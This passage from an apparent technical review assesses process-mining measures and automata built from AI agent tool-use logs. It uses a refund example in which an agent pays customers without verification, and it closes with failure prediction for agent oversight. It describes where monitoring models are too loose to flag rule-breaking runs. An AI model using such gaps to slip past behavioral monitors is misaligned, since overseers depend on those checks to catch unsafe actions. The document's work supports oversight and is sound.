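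Smoothing adds 1 to the count for each of the three possible moves. The probabilities are then 11/16 for verification, 4/16 for staying in the same state and 1/16 for an unverified refund. In the model, the agent must eventually leave this state, so it eventually pays an unverified refund with probability 1/12, or about 8%. With 1,000 runs in the same proportions, that probability would be 0.1%. Both figures come only from the added 1 and the size of the log, because nobody has ever seen an unverified refund.

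ProbGuard lets an engineer rule out impossible steps before smoothing. For example, if the refund tool itself rejects unverified customers, the engineer can rule out refunds to them, and the predicted probability of zero is justified. Otherwise the step has to stay in the model, and its probability remains a guess.

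## Simplicity, and the trade-offs among the measures

Extra states would let the refund chain record whether the agent has verified the customer, but they also give an overseer more to read. In the directly-follows automaton, an analyst can split s into two states, one for a search before verification and one for a search after it. This removes the path s, r, e and raises escaping-edges precision from 0.71 to 0.85, while adding only one state and no steps. With many rules the model can become much larger, because each yes-or-no fact it has to track can double its number of states.

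Simplicity, the last of the four dimensions, is how small and readable a model is. Measuring it requires no log. Unlike precision, it should depend on how the model is drawn. If two nets allow the same runs, the one with fewer silent transitions is usually easier to read.

### What to count

Schalk and Polyvyanyy (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define 17 measures of a Petri net's complexity. Three of them cover most of what people mean by a complicated diagram:

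- Size is the number of places plus the number of transitions.
- Control-flow complexity adds up the exits of every place that offers a choice, plus one for each transition that starts parallel branches.
- Density is the number of arcs divided by the largest number the net could have, 2 × transitions × (places − 1).

To compare the refund models, one can draw each as a net with one start place and one end place. Each state of the automaton becomes a place and each step a transition. The trace model has one branch per recorded trace.

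| Model | Size | Control-flow complexity | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower model | 9 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Directly-follows automaton | 13 | 7 | 0.25 |
| Concurrent net | 13 | 5 | 0.21 |
| Trace model | 21 | 3 | 0.11 |

The trace model is the most complex by size but the simplest by the other two measures. Its only choice is at the start, and each branch after that is a straight line. The concurrent net's score of 5 is too high because its one choice, whether to pay, is counted twice, at the place after v and at the place after s. Size also depends on how a model is drawn. If the branches of the trace model share their common parts, it shrinks from 21 nodes to 15 and still allows the same three runs.

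The usual counts for automata are states and steps, which can also hide branching. Three of the automata that Cho and colleagues extracted have 25 states each, but the state with the most exits leads to 9 others for WebArena, 12 for the desktop dataset AgentNet and 15 for SWE-agent. About half of all steps in the SWE-agent runs lead to a single state, user:text, which Cho and colleagues call the automaton's hub. A reader can predict little about the agent's next step from such a state.

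Size is still the most common proxy for readability. Buijs, van Dongen and van der Aalst (2013), in *Quality Dimensions in Process Discovery*, cite research that found it to be the main indicator of complexity. But Schalk and Polyvyanyy report an experiment by Reijers and colleagues in which the measures that best predicted how well people understood a model were based on connectors, the points where paths split or join. The reader's experience mattered more than any of these measures. Names also affect readability, which counting nodes doesn't measure. Even a small automaton is hard to read if its states have names like user:versioneer and user:tool:of.

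Buijs and colleagues use a different measure in their own experiments. It lowers a model's simplicity score for every activity that the model repeats or omits, so any model that contains each activity exactly once gets a perfect score. One of their models arranges seven activities in nested parallel branches, loops and optional steps. It scores 1.000, although few people could work out which runs it allows.

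Size can also be measured in bits. Cho and colleagues calculate that the SWE-agent automaton takes 340 bits to write down, about 0.1% of what the runs themselves take, and compare this with 1.8% for the compression program gzip. The comparison is misleading because only gzip's file can restore the runs. To restore them from the automaton, one would also have to encode each step. By the paper's figures, a step takes 4.59 bits if all activities are equally likely and 1.07 bits with the automaton's probabilities, so the runs would take up about 23% of their original size.

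### Two tests with readers

A more direct way to measure readability is to ask people questions about a model and count the correct answers. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) did this for a tool that displays the Graphectory graph of a coding agent's run. The tool uses different colors for localization, patching and validation, and clicking a node opens the step's original text.

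Five people, from near-beginners to professional developers, used both this tool and SWE-agent's plain command-line viewer. They had ten minutes with each to complete five tasks on a set of 25 runs. Each task was to find a run with some property, such as a command repeated at least 20 times or a tool output longer than 20,000 characters. The participants gave 21 correct answers out of 25 with the tool's graphs, compared with 2 out of 25 with the command-line viewer. Three of them finished all five tasks in under eight minutes using the graphs.

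The difference is large, but the test favored the graphs. All participants used the command-line viewer first, so they had already practiced the tasks, though on different runs, when they saw the graphs. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the small convenience sample and the choice of tasks that suit visual search. Four of the five tasks were about counts and lengths, which a short script could find without a viewer. None required participants to work out what the agent usually does or what it might do next.

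It is also unclear how much the graphs' small size helped. Across 3,973 runs, the raw logs average 35,664 lines and the graphs only 35 nodes. Merging repeated actions accounts for very little of this reduction, since it shrinks a graph by only about 15% on average. The rest comes from hiding the text behind the nodes, where a reader can still open it. The test is therefore better evidence that a good index to the full record helps than that a small model can replace the record.

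Cho and colleagues ran a test with a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, as the reader. They gave it the beginning of a run from the retail tasks of τ²-bench and had it predict the next recorded activity. They varied what else the prompt contained and scored 1,095 predictions for each format.

| Added to the beginning of the run | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.6% |
| Typical workflows from successful runs (Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier method) | 52.9% |
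| The automaton's current state, transitions and full structure | 52.2% |
| The same, plus likely sequences of several steps | 49.2% |
| The full structure of an automaton built only from successful runs | 50.3% |
| Minimal summary: probabilities of the next step and the 15 likeliest sequences from the current state | 65.1% |

The minimal summary and the full structure describe the same automaton, yet accuracy differs by almost 13 percentage points. Cho and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant states and transitions that obscure the useful information. That is plausible, since adding material to the full structure lowered accuracy further. But the minimal summary also states the probabilities in ordinary language, so the formats differ in more than length. Removing one part of the full structure at a time would have tested the explanation better.

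The 65.1% is probably somewhat inflated as well, because the researchers chose the minimal format on this same dataset. They then used it on seven other datasets and it beat Agent Workflow Memory on all of them, by 0.8 to 25.3 points. They compared the formats only on the retail tasks. By comparison, a small neural network trained on the retail runs correctly predicted 80.7% of next activities without any automaton, although on a larger set of test steps.

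The minimal summary is also specific to its task, since it lists only what is likely to come next from the current state. An auditor checking whether any path leads to a refund without verification needs the states and transitions that this format leaves out, because an unlikely path would not be among the 15 most likely.

### The refund example in one table

The table below brings together the scores of the four refund models. Precision is the escaping-edges version, generalization is the version that counts visits to each state, and size is places plus transitions. The F-score combines fitness and precision:

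F = 2 × fitness × precision / (fitness + precision).

This is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of the two is low.

| Model | Fitness | Precision | F-score | Generalization | Size | s, v, e (harmless) | s, r, e (unverified refund) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower model | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 9 | allowed | allowed |
| Directly-follows automaton | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 13 | excluded | allowed |
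| Concurrent net | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 13 | allowed | excluded |
| Trace model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 21 | excluded | excluded |

The automaton and the concurrent net have the same fitness, generalization and size, and differ only in precision. Yet for each unseen run, one model accepts it and the other rejects it.

The trace model, which merely stores the log, has the highest F-score. This would be true for any log, because a trace model has perfect fitness and precision by construction.

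The F-score can also favor an incomplete model. The refund model that allows only vsre and svre has an average fitness of 0.97. Its precision is 1.00, because alignment replaces the two vse runs with vsre before precision is calculated. Its F-score is therefore 0.99, higher than the concurrent net's 0.97, although the model leaves out every customer who did not get a refund.

### Leaving out a dimension

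Buijs and colleagues tested what happens when an algorithm optimizes only some of the four dimensions. Their Evolutionary Tree Miner starts with random process trees, which are models where each branching point arranges the parts beneath it as a sequence, a choice, a loop or parallel steps. For up to 1,000 generations, it changes the trees at random or where an alignment shows an error, and keeps those with the best weighted score.

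The log came from a simulated loan process with seven activities, A to G, and held 100 runs with 11 distinct traces. These are the scores of the trees that the algorithm found:

| Dimensions optimized | Fitness | Precision | Simplicity | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.737 | 0.681 |
| Precision | 0.449 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.797 |
| Simplicity | 0.504 | 0.587 | 1.000 | 0.661 |
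| Generalization | 0.961 | 0.394 | 0.923 | 0.916 |
| Fitness and precision | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.560 | 0.657 |
| Fitness and simplicity | 1.000 | 0.387 | 1.000 | 0.892 |
| Fitness and generalization | 1.000 | 0.214 | 1.000 | 0.906 |
| All except precision | 1.000 | 0.234 | 1.000 | 0.906 |
| All four | 0.992 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.889 |

When a measure is left out, the search finds trees with flaws that the measure would have penalized. With precision alone, the algorithm found a tree whose only run is C, B, C, although every recorded run starts with A. The tree counts as perfectly precise because alignment matches every recorded run to that one path, so no part of the tree goes unused. With only fitness and precision, the search produced a trace model. Without precision, it produced trees that allow almost anything, much like a flower model.

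The researchers conclude that none of the four measures should be left out, but their results support a weaker claim. Leaving out only simplicity, or only generalization, produced the same tree as optimizing all four. The results got worse only when both were missing. This makes sense because both measures penalize repeated activities. Generalization here depends on how often the recorded runs visited each part of the tree, so repeating an activity lowers the score by dividing its visits among the copies. Simplicity also falls when activities are repeated, so on this log either measure is enough to stop the search from listing traces.

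Even the tree that does well on all four dimensions is wrong about activity D, which checks whether the customer is already in the system. In the simulated process, logged-in customers skip D, as happened in 10 of the 100 runs. The tree makes D compulsory because making it optional would have lost more on the other dimensions than the 0.008 gained in fitness.

### Weights, fronts and minimum scores

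Giving fitness more weight can fix this problem but create another. When Buijs and colleagues made fitness ten times as important as each other dimension, the new tree allowed customers to skip D and had perfect fitness. But it also allowed a loan decision without the credit check (B) and the calculation of the customer's loan capacity (C), which never happens in the log or the real process and would be about as serious for a lender as an unverified refund.

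The researchers also scored the process that generated the log. It matched the new tree on fitness but scored lower on the other three dimensions. Its precision was lower because the log did not contain all of its possible runs, and its simplicity and generalization were lower because skipping D required an extra silent step. The true process would therefore score below the tree that lets the lender skip the credit check under any set of positive weights.

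Weights are also hard to set in advance. On three logs from Dutch municipalities, a change that slightly raised fitness could have very different costs:

| Log | Weight of fitness | Change in fitness | Change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 runs | from 1 to 10 | 0.901 to 0.996 | 0.989 to 0.775 |
| 444 runs | from 1 to 10 | 0.863 to 0.964 | 0.982 to 0.415 |
| 274 runs | from 1 to 1,000 | 0.995 to 1.000 | 1.000 to 0.502 |

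The refund example is just as sensitive. If fitness, precision and generalization count equally, the concurrent net averages 0.957 and the trace model 0.952. The trace model scores higher once precision counts about 1.3 times as much as generalization. It would also score higher with equal weights if the log had 100 runs in the same proportions, because its generalization score would rise to 0.999. With the same weights, a sensible model may therefore score highest on a short log and a list of traces on a longer one. Adding a term for size would lower the list's score, but someone would have to decide how many extra nodes a 0.01 gain in precision justifies.

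A Pareto front compares models without weighting the dimensions. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. The front consists of all the models that no other model dominates, and a person chooses among them. Buijs and colleagues came to prefer this approach to fixing weights beforehand.

In one of the paper's examples, learner drivers take lessons for either a car or a motorbike, then the same theory exam, then the matching practical test. A model with a single theory exam allows someone to take car lessons and then the motorbike test. Duplicating the exam prevents this because the model can then keep track of which lessons were taken. It raises precision from 0.937 to 1.000, but lowers simplicity from 0.952 to 0.909 and generalization from 0.407 to 0.361. Both versions are on the Pareto front, so the user can compare the gain in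 precision with the losses in simplicity and generalization. Splitting the search state in the refund automaton involves the same kind of trade-off.

But a front keeps the extreme models. In the refund example, these are the flower model, which is the smallest, and the trace model, which is the most precise. Their loan example's front even includes the tree that can only produce C, B, C. The refund front also drops the directly-follows automaton, because the concurrent net is more precise and equal on everything else. If the refund tool accepts unverified customers, dropping the automaton also removes its warning about s, r, e. Whether the front drops the automaton depends on how one measures size. Written as an automaton, the concurrent net has six states, one more than the directly-follows automaton, so counting states would put the directly-follows automaton back on the front.

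A Pareto front works no better than weights for the true loan process, because the tree without a compulsory credit check dominates it and so keeps it off the front. Fronts can also contain a very large number of models. Buijs and colleagues remove models with similar scores, and they name explaining the remaining differences to users as the main open challenge. Removing models this way is risky, because two models can tie on three dimensions and still differ on whether they allow unverified refunds.

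A third approach is to set a minimum fitness and choose among the models that reach it. Buijs and colleagues argue that the other dimensions mean little if a model cannot reproduce the log. Setting a minimum is sensible because it prevents high precision from making up for missing behavior, but average fitness is a poor basis for it. A threshold of 0.95 would admit the refund model without any vse runs, and even 0.99 would admit the loan tree that makes D compulsory.

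It is safer to require that the model reproduce every trace above some frequency and every recorded run that broke a rule. A second requirement can be that it distinguish any cases the overseer needs to tell apart, such as refunds before and after verification. The choice among the remaining models can then be based on precision, performance on new runs and size. All four refund models meet the fitness requirement, so the choice among them depends on the other criteria.

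### Does the best balance depend on the purpose?

If the shop wants an alarm that sounds whenever the agent takes a step the model excludes, the concurrent net is the best of the four models. It is the only one that would trigger the alarm for the unverified refund but not for the harmless run.

An engineer looking for weaknesses to test would get more from the automaton. Its escaping edges include the unverified refund, which the engineer can try on the refund tool. Allowing an unrecorded run helps the engineer even if the run turns out to be impossible, because a failed attempt takes only a few minutes. The same extra path could needlessly worry the shop's manager if it appeared in a summary.

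If unverified refunds are possible, the concurrent net misdescribes the agent but is still the right model to use as an alarm. No weighting of the four dimensions can distinguish the two uses, because the model, the log and all the scores are the same in both. The uses differ in how much harm each kind of error does, and the shop can estimate that only once it knows what it will use the model for.

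The scores can still rule out models that are unfit for nearly any purpose, such as one that omits a fifth of the recorded conversations. Among the rest, it makes sense to keep more than one. Cho and colleagues' automata take at most 110 milliseconds to build, so the shop could build a strict model for its alarm and a looser one for finding tests, without deciding which is better overall.

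## What the measures show on public tool-use logs

The largest set of scores for models of real agents comes from Cho and colleagues, who in August 2026 published automata built from nearly 32,000 runs in twelve public datasets.

They shuffled each dataset, built an automaton from 80% of the runs and tested it on the other 20%. For comparison, they ran nine other methods on the same training runs. Four of these (RPNI, EDSM, Alergia and k-Tails) learn automata by merging states. The other five were three standard process miners, Agent Workflow Memory, and a hidden Markov model, whose states have no labels.

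They built their own automata as in the refund example. They put the runs into a tree, merged nodes reached by the same activity, and dropped steps that occurred only once, unless such a step was the only way out of its state. The result depends only on how often each activity directly follows each other activity, so a program could skip the tree and count neighboring pairs.

| Dataset | Task | Runs | Activities | States, automaton | States, Alergia | States, RPNI | Held-out fitness of the automaton |
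|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Odyssey | Smartphone apps | 7,735 | 6 | 7 | 24 | 21,255 | 1.000 |
| Mind2Web | Websites | 500 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 476 | 1.000 |
| Who_and_When | Teams of agents | 184 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 971 | 1.000 |
| SWE-smith | Coding | 500 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11,631 | 1.000 |
| ATBench | Safety tests | 1,000 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 899 | 1.000 |
| τ²-bench airline | Customer service | 800 | 17 | 18 | 23 | 6,506 | 1.000 |
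| τ²-bench retail | Customer service | 1,824 | 18 | 19 | 25 | 14,249 | 1.000 |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 2,000 | 24 | 25 | 35 | 59,510 | 0.999 |
| WebArena | Websites | 8,337 | 24 | 25 | 149 | 382 | 1.000 |
| AgentNet | Desktop programs | 5,000 | 24 | 25 | 45 | 62,495 | 1.000 |
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 2,166 | 26 | 27 | 31 | 38,232 | 0.997 |
| τ²-bench telecom | Customer service | 1,824 | 42 | 43 | 75 | 63,897 | 1.000 |

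The datasets differ in what they contain. Who_and_When contains only failures, SWE-smith is synthetic, and Mind2Web holds reference demonstrations of tasks rather than an agent's own attempts.

### Size and stability

The automata have 7 to 43 states, while RPNI's have up to 63,897. We can learn little about the automata from this difference, because RPNI needs examples of forbidden runs to determine which states it can merge, and agent logs contain none. Cho and colleagues also stopped RPNI after 120 seconds on most datasets. The ratio between the two sizes, which reaches 3,036, therefore mostly reflects the number of nodes in the tree RPNI started with.

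Alergia is a fairer rival because it learns from positive examples alone. It reaches nearly the same fitness with between one and six times as many states. Those extra states could be waste, or they could hold something useful, such as whether the agent has already verified the customer. The researchers tried shuffled runs only on their own automata and RPNI's. Trying them on Alergia's would show whether the smaller automata give up precision for their size. (The hidden Markov models match the automata in size only because the researchers set them to the same number of states.)

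The choice of activity names determines both the size of these automata and their stability. The number of states stayed the same across five random splits, which requires only that every activity appear in each training set. The steps between states could still differ. A better test would compare the automata from two splits by dividing the number of steps they share by the total number of distinct steps in both. Cho and colleagues report this ratio for SWE-agent's successful and failed runs (0.206), but not for the random splits.

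### Nearly perfect fitness on new runs

Fitness on the held-out runs was at least 0.997 on every dataset. Reaching 0.99 took only 240 of the 1,600 training runs on SWE-agent and 8 of the 147 on Who_and_When. Cho and colleagues list the gap between training and test fitness for four datasets, and it never exceeded 0.003 in either direction. They conclude that the automata do not overfit, and for pairs of neighboring activities that seems right. But EDSM's one-state models, which accept everything, would also have no gap, so the result does not rule out that the automata are too loose.

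The average fitness also does not show how many runs fit completely. SWE-agent runs average 87 steps, so a fitness of 0.999 means that each run has, on average, roughly 0.09 steps that the automaton does not allow. If no run had more than one such step, about 9% of the held-out runs would not fit completely.

The researchers scored real runs by the share of steps that fit, but they counted an altered run as rejected as soon as one step failed. A real run with one odd step in 87 therefore counts as 99% fitting, while an altered run with one odd step counts as caught. Both conventions are defensible, but together they make the automaton look better on both tests. The researchers could make the results comparable by reporting how many unaltered held-out runs have at least one failed step.

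### A tool's answer after every call

The automata reject nearly all random and shuffled runs, which suggests that they capture the order in which agents work. On the coding datasets, however, most of that order may be a much simpler pattern.

In SWE-agent's log, half of all steps are the hub activity user:text, which is the answer to a command. The automaton has no step from user:text back to itself, so commands and answers must alternate almost perfectly. SWE-smith shows the same pattern, with answers making up 47.2% of steps.

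If a run of 20 steps alternates between commands and answers, only about one shuffle in 92,000 preserves the alternation. A model that enforced only this rule would therefore also reject nearly all shuffled runs. It would catch most insertions, deletions and swaps of neighboring steps too, because they break the alternation, except when a step is added or removed at the end or beginning of a run. The automata rejected 97% to 100% of runs with these changes on the two coding datasets. Replacing one command with another leaves the alternation intact, and when Cho and colleagues replaced random activities, rejection fell to 87% on SWE-agent and 81% on SWE-smith.

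Alternation could also explain why the SWE-agent automaton allows only about a tenth of the 576 possible activity pairs, since only 46 of the 576 (8%) combine user:text with another activity.

Recording the answers has a worse effect on the model. The automaton's state is the latest activity, so after each answer the state no longer shows which command came before. Suppose the refund agent's log had an activity t for the tool's answer after every v, s and r. Each of the five vsre runs would become vtstrte, and the other runs would change in the same way. The directly-follows automaton of this log allows v, s, r or e after any t, so it accepts runs in which the agent refunds five times in a row or refunds without verifying. Escaping-edges precision drops from 0.71 to 0.52, yet the automaton rejects 99.9% of random seven-step runs.

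The customer-service logs, where a skipped check matters most, also have this feature. In the retail runs, the call get_order_details always leads to the activity tool:text, and the automaton's best-connected state has exits to 16 of the 18 activities.

Shuffling only the commands and leaving every answer in place would show how much the automata capture about the agent's own choices. The SWE-agent automaton would probably accept nearly all of the shuffled runs, since almost every pair of consecutive events in them includes an answer. Building the automaton from a log without answers would be an improvement in any case, because the state would then be the agent's latest action.

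### Predicting the next step

Cho and colleagues also turned the automata into Markov chains and measured their cross-entropy in bits per step, using repeated five-fold cross-validation on five datasets.

| Predictor | SWE-smith | SWE-agent | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall frequency of each activity | 2.46 | 2.85 | 2.44 |
| RPNI | 3.85 | 4.28 | 3.40 |
| Automaton | 0.64 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
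| Logistic regression on up to seven earlier activities | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| The same, with the automaton's state added | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

RPNI does worse than plain frequencies because it spreads the data over thousands of states, most of which appear in only a few runs. The automaton uses 62% fewer bits than plain frequencies.

The improvement does not come from using an automaton, though. A table of how often each activity follows each other activity gives the same predictions, because the automaton's state is just the latest activity. The researchers found that the two agree to within 0.0009 bits on all twelve datasets.

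They also found that, with a fixed smoothing method, adding the automaton's state to a record of the last few activities lowered cross-entropy from 0.735 to 0.580 bits on average over six datasets. This is puzzling because the state adds practically no information beyond the latest activity, which the record already contains. The gain probably comes from how the smoothing method weights its evidence when the state in effect supplies the latest activity as a separate input. Repeating the comparison with the latest activity in place of the state would test this. If the gain stays the same, the automaton isn't needed for it.

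Longer memory helps more. A small LSTM, a neural network that reads the run so far, reached 0.507 bits on SWE-agent's test runs. Cho and colleagues' tables show a difference of 0.18 bits between the LSTM and their best method on this dataset, although they write that the difference stays within 0.05 bits on every shared dataset. The comparison is approximate because the LSTM was tested on a single split. On the same 22,288 steps, the LSTM's first guess was right 85.0% of the time and the automaton's 65.7%.

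Nearly half of those steps are answers, which are easy to predict. If both predictors get all the answers right, the automaton correctly predicts about a third of the agent's own actions, and the LSTM about 70%. The agent's next action therefore depends a good deal on what happened before the last step, and the automaton discards this information.

Some of the scores come from different versions of the same log. The automaton's first guess on SWE-smith was right in 100.0% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with a cross-entropy of 0.64 bits. In that test, always guessing the most common activity was right 50.0% of the time. Two strictly alternating activities would produce both percentages, so the log probably recorded only who was acting, not which of the nine activities took place. The number of activities listed for SWE-agent also varies between tables, from 18 to 27. Comparisons between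 methods would be more reliable if every test used one fixed log per dataset.

### How the standard miners did

The three process miners came from the PM4Py library and ran with default settings. The Alpha Miner uses pairs of neighboring activities to determine which activities are ordered, exclusive or parallel, then builds a net from these relations. The Heuristic Miner also starts from pairs, but uses their frequencies to ignore rare ones. The Inductive Miner repeatedly splits the log into sequences, choices, loops and parallel blocks.

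Cho and colleagues describe the results as covering all twelve datasets, but they list ten, without ATBench and OSWorld. The Inductive Miner's fitness rounds to 1.00 on all ten. (They count eight as perfect, probably because the unrounded fitness was 0.996 on Who_and_When and 0.999 on SWE-agent.)

| Dataset | Activities in the log | Inductive Miner, precision | Heuristic Miner, fitness | Heuristic Miner, precision | Alpha Miner, fitness | Alpha Miner, precision |
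|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | 4 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| GUI-Odyssey | 6 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Mind2Web | 7 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Who_and_When | 8 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| SWE-smith | 9 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| τ²-bench airline | 17 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| τ²-bench retail | 18 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
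| SWE-agent | 24 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| WebArena | 24 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| AgentNet | 24 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The Alpha Miner fails everywhere. Its nets miss much of the recorded behavior and still allow far too much.

The best precision in the table, 0.80 on the telecom tasks, should be given little weight because the miners evidently received a much coarser version of the full telecom log. The full log has 42 activities, and the Alpha Miner draws one transition per activity, but its telecom net has only 4 transitions. The researchers attribute the high precision to the strictness of the telecom workflow. On the other logs, the Heuristic Miner's best precision is 0.64.

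The Inductive Miner's precision falls almost steadily as the number of activities rises, and the product of the two is between 1.7 and 3.1 on every dataset. A flower model would show this pattern if two or three different steps typically follow a prefix, because its escaping-edges precision is the average number of different next steps after a prefix in the log, divided by the number of activities. Cho and colleagues call the miners' results "flower models". The numbers support that description, but confirming it would require the flower model's own score on each log.

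They then contrast these scores with their automaton's rejection of nearly all random runs. The two sets of numbers are on different scales because the miners' scores come from PM4Py's precision calculation, which counts escaping edges.

A rough estimate of the automaton's precision allows a comparison with the miners. The SWE-agent automaton has about 60 transitions between its 25 states, and 15 of them leave its best-connected state. If that state is user:text, as seems likely, the automaton allows 15 next activities about half of the time and about two otherwise, or 8.4 on average. Because most prefixes in this log are unique, its precision would be about 1/8.4, or 0.12, and slightly higher if the estimate accounted for the shared beginnings of runs. The Inductive Miner scored 0.13 on this log and the Heuristic Miner 0.20. For SWE-smith, the same calculation gives the automaton about 0.26,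 between the miners' 0.23 and 0.36.

So the automata may be no more precise than the models they are supposed to improve on. Settling this would take little work, because PM4Py can score an automaton once someone converts it to a Petri net, and the miners' nets can be tested on the same random, shuffled and altered runs.

### A much higher score on simulated business logs

The Inductive Miner can achieve far higher precision on other logs. In *tok*, a paper on a text notation for business process diagrams, Deja (2026) tested it on logs simulated from 47 published diagrams, with 500 runs per diagram. Fitness was again perfect, but median precision was 0.947, compared with 0.20 on the ten agent logs. The lowest precision among the 47 was 0.417.

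Part of the gap comes from the difference between simulated and real logs, whoever produced them. In *Automated Discovery of Process Models from Event Logs*, the Inductive Miner's precision on twelve public logs, mostly of office work, ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, with a median of about 0.57. Even these scores may be inflated, because most of the logs had gone through a filter that made them less complex, according to *Striking a new balance in accuracy and simplicity* (2021). The miner's fitness was as low as 0.82, so it also left out some behavior itself.

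Settings alone can change precision a lot. One of the twelve logs records how Italian police handled traffic fines, and the miner's precision on it was 0.70. In *Automated Event Log Generation from Unstructured Text Using Finetuned LLMs*, Seeth, Tavares and Schuster (2026) used a sample of the same log that kept at least one run of every rare kind. With perfect fitness, the Inductive Miner's precision was 0.40, while the Heuristic Miner's was 0.90. The Inductive Miner's low precision is therefore not limited to agent logs, and a difference of 0.3 between two papers may have nothing to do with the process.

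The simulation also made high scores more likely. Deja gave the branches at most choices equal probability, so 500 runs had a good chance of showing nearly everything a diagram allows. In real logs some branches are rare, and a model loses precision when it allows combinations missing from the log. Deja acknowledges that the simulated logs lack the frequencies of real work. The simulated logs are also much less varied. Half of them had 116 or fewer distinct traces in 500 runs, compared with 1,730 in SWE-agent's 2,000 runs.

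None of this fully explains scores as low as 0.10 to 0.17 on the agent logs with 17 or more activities. Having many activities does not by itself cause such low scores. The miner's precision was between 0.55 and 0.58 on four of the five public business logs from Dutch municipalities, which have 62 to 82 activities each.

The tools' responses are a more likely cause. The Inductive Miner includes each activity only once in its model. If the same response follows every command, the model can fit the log only with a loop in which the agent picks any command, gets a response and picks again, which is nearly a flower model. Business diagrams seldom have a step that recurs after every other step.

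The agent logs also mix many tasks. Mind2Web covers 137 websites and GUI-Odyssey covers 201 apps, while each simulated log came from a single diagram. Pooling the logs of many unrelated offices would probably produce a loose model too.

An analyst could separate these causes by mining the agent logs again without the answers, and then one task at a time. If precision stays low, the remaining possible cause is variety in the agents' own behavior. The analyst could test that by simulating a log from a known model with as many choices as the agent seems to have, and checking whether the miner scores just as badly on it.

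### One automaton for four language models

In τ²-bench, four language models did the same tasks with the same tools. For each set of tasks, Cho and colleagues built one automaton from all four models' runs, and each automaton replayed every model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. They take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the structure of an agent's behavior more than the language model does.

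The separate automata, each built from one language model's runs, are more informative. They replayed new runs of the same model with a fitness of 0.999 to 1.000, compared with averages of 0.962 to 0.990 on the other models' runs. An airline run has about 25 steps, so a run by a different model contains roughly one unfamiliar step, while a new run by the same model contains almost none. The models' automata share 80% to 92% of their steps.

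Even if two language models had identical automata, they could behave quite differently. On τ²-bench, the automaton built from successful runs has exactly the same structure as the one built from failed runs. A structure that doesn't distinguish success from failure can't show that two language models behave alike either. Transition frequencies might show this. One could encode the first model's runs with the second model's Markov chain and count how many more bits that takes than encoding them with the first model's own chain.

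τ²-bench cannot show whether the software matters more than the language model, because all four models had the same tools and instructions for each set of tasks. Testing this would also require running a single language model on the same tasks with two different prompts or sets of tools. The researchers' conclusion would have direct support if fitness fell further after a change of prompt than after a change of language model.

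## Whether the model helps the people who oversee the agent

A behavior model can score well on every measure and still not help an overseer. People use such a model to predict which runs will fail, raise an alarm during a run, find the cause of a problem, check a rule, or change the agent. For each task, the fair comparison is with a simpler method, such as counting tool calls, applied to the same log.

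### Predicting failure

Cho and colleagues tried to predict failure on nine datasets that record how each run turned out. A run's fitness predicted failure no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50, because failed and successful runs both replay almost perfectly.

Other features worked much better. The researchers replayed each run through the automaton and recorded how often it visited each state, how long the messages in each state were and how often errors occurred. They added five measures of how improbable the run's steps were and trained a classifier on all these features. On new runs, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.70 for SWE-smith to 0.94 for the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. It was 0.89 on ATBench, whose labels separate safe runs from unsafe ones.

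The automaton's contribution is less clear. Its state is just the latest activity, so the number of visits to a state and its error rate are the same as the activity's number of occurrences and error rate. The measures of improbability need only a table of neighboring pairs of activities. An analyst could compute all these features without building an automaton.

A comparison on SWE-agent supports this doubt. Cho and colleagues used the same simple classifier on both sets of features and got an AUROC of 0.813 from the per-state features and 0.793 from features of the activity sequence alone. The gap is about as large as the variation between random splits of the data. The per-state features also included message lengths and error rates, which the sequence features lacked, so even this small gain may not come from the states. Six plain statistics of the sequence, such as its length and variety,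 already gave an AUROC of 0.782.

A more detailed automaton did not help either. Under the same procedure, Alergia's automata had a lower cross-validated AUROC on eight of nine datasets and an equal one on the ninth. Alergia spreads the runs over more states, which leaves fewer observations in each. An automaton that tracks more of the agent's history can therefore be worse for prediction.

Cho and colleagues also compared their method with ProbGuard, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues' system for estimating the probability that an agent will stay safe. They gave ProbGuard the same runs and reported the best of 20 settings for each dataset. ProbGuard averaged an AUROC of 0.641 over five datasets, compared with 0.817 for their own features.

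This comparison leaves out ProbGuard's main component, the questions that an expert derives from a safety rule to define the states, such as whether the stove is on. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such questions for these datasets. They instead used the latest activity as the state and treated activities that were more common in failed runs as unsafe. ProbGuard was also given no message lengths or error rates, and it was tested on predicting failed tasks, although it is meant to predict broken safety rules. The five datasets did not include ATBench, the one with safety labels. A fairer test would be possible on τ²-bench, whose customer-service agents work under written policies that an expert could turn into questions.

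All these predictions use complete runs. One of the strongest signs of success on SWE-agent was reaching the step where the agent submits its patch, which nobody can know until the end. By then, an overseer can often check the outcome directly, for example by running the project's tests. A prediction is still useful when checking takes a lot of work, but it comes too late to stop the agent.

### Alarms during a run

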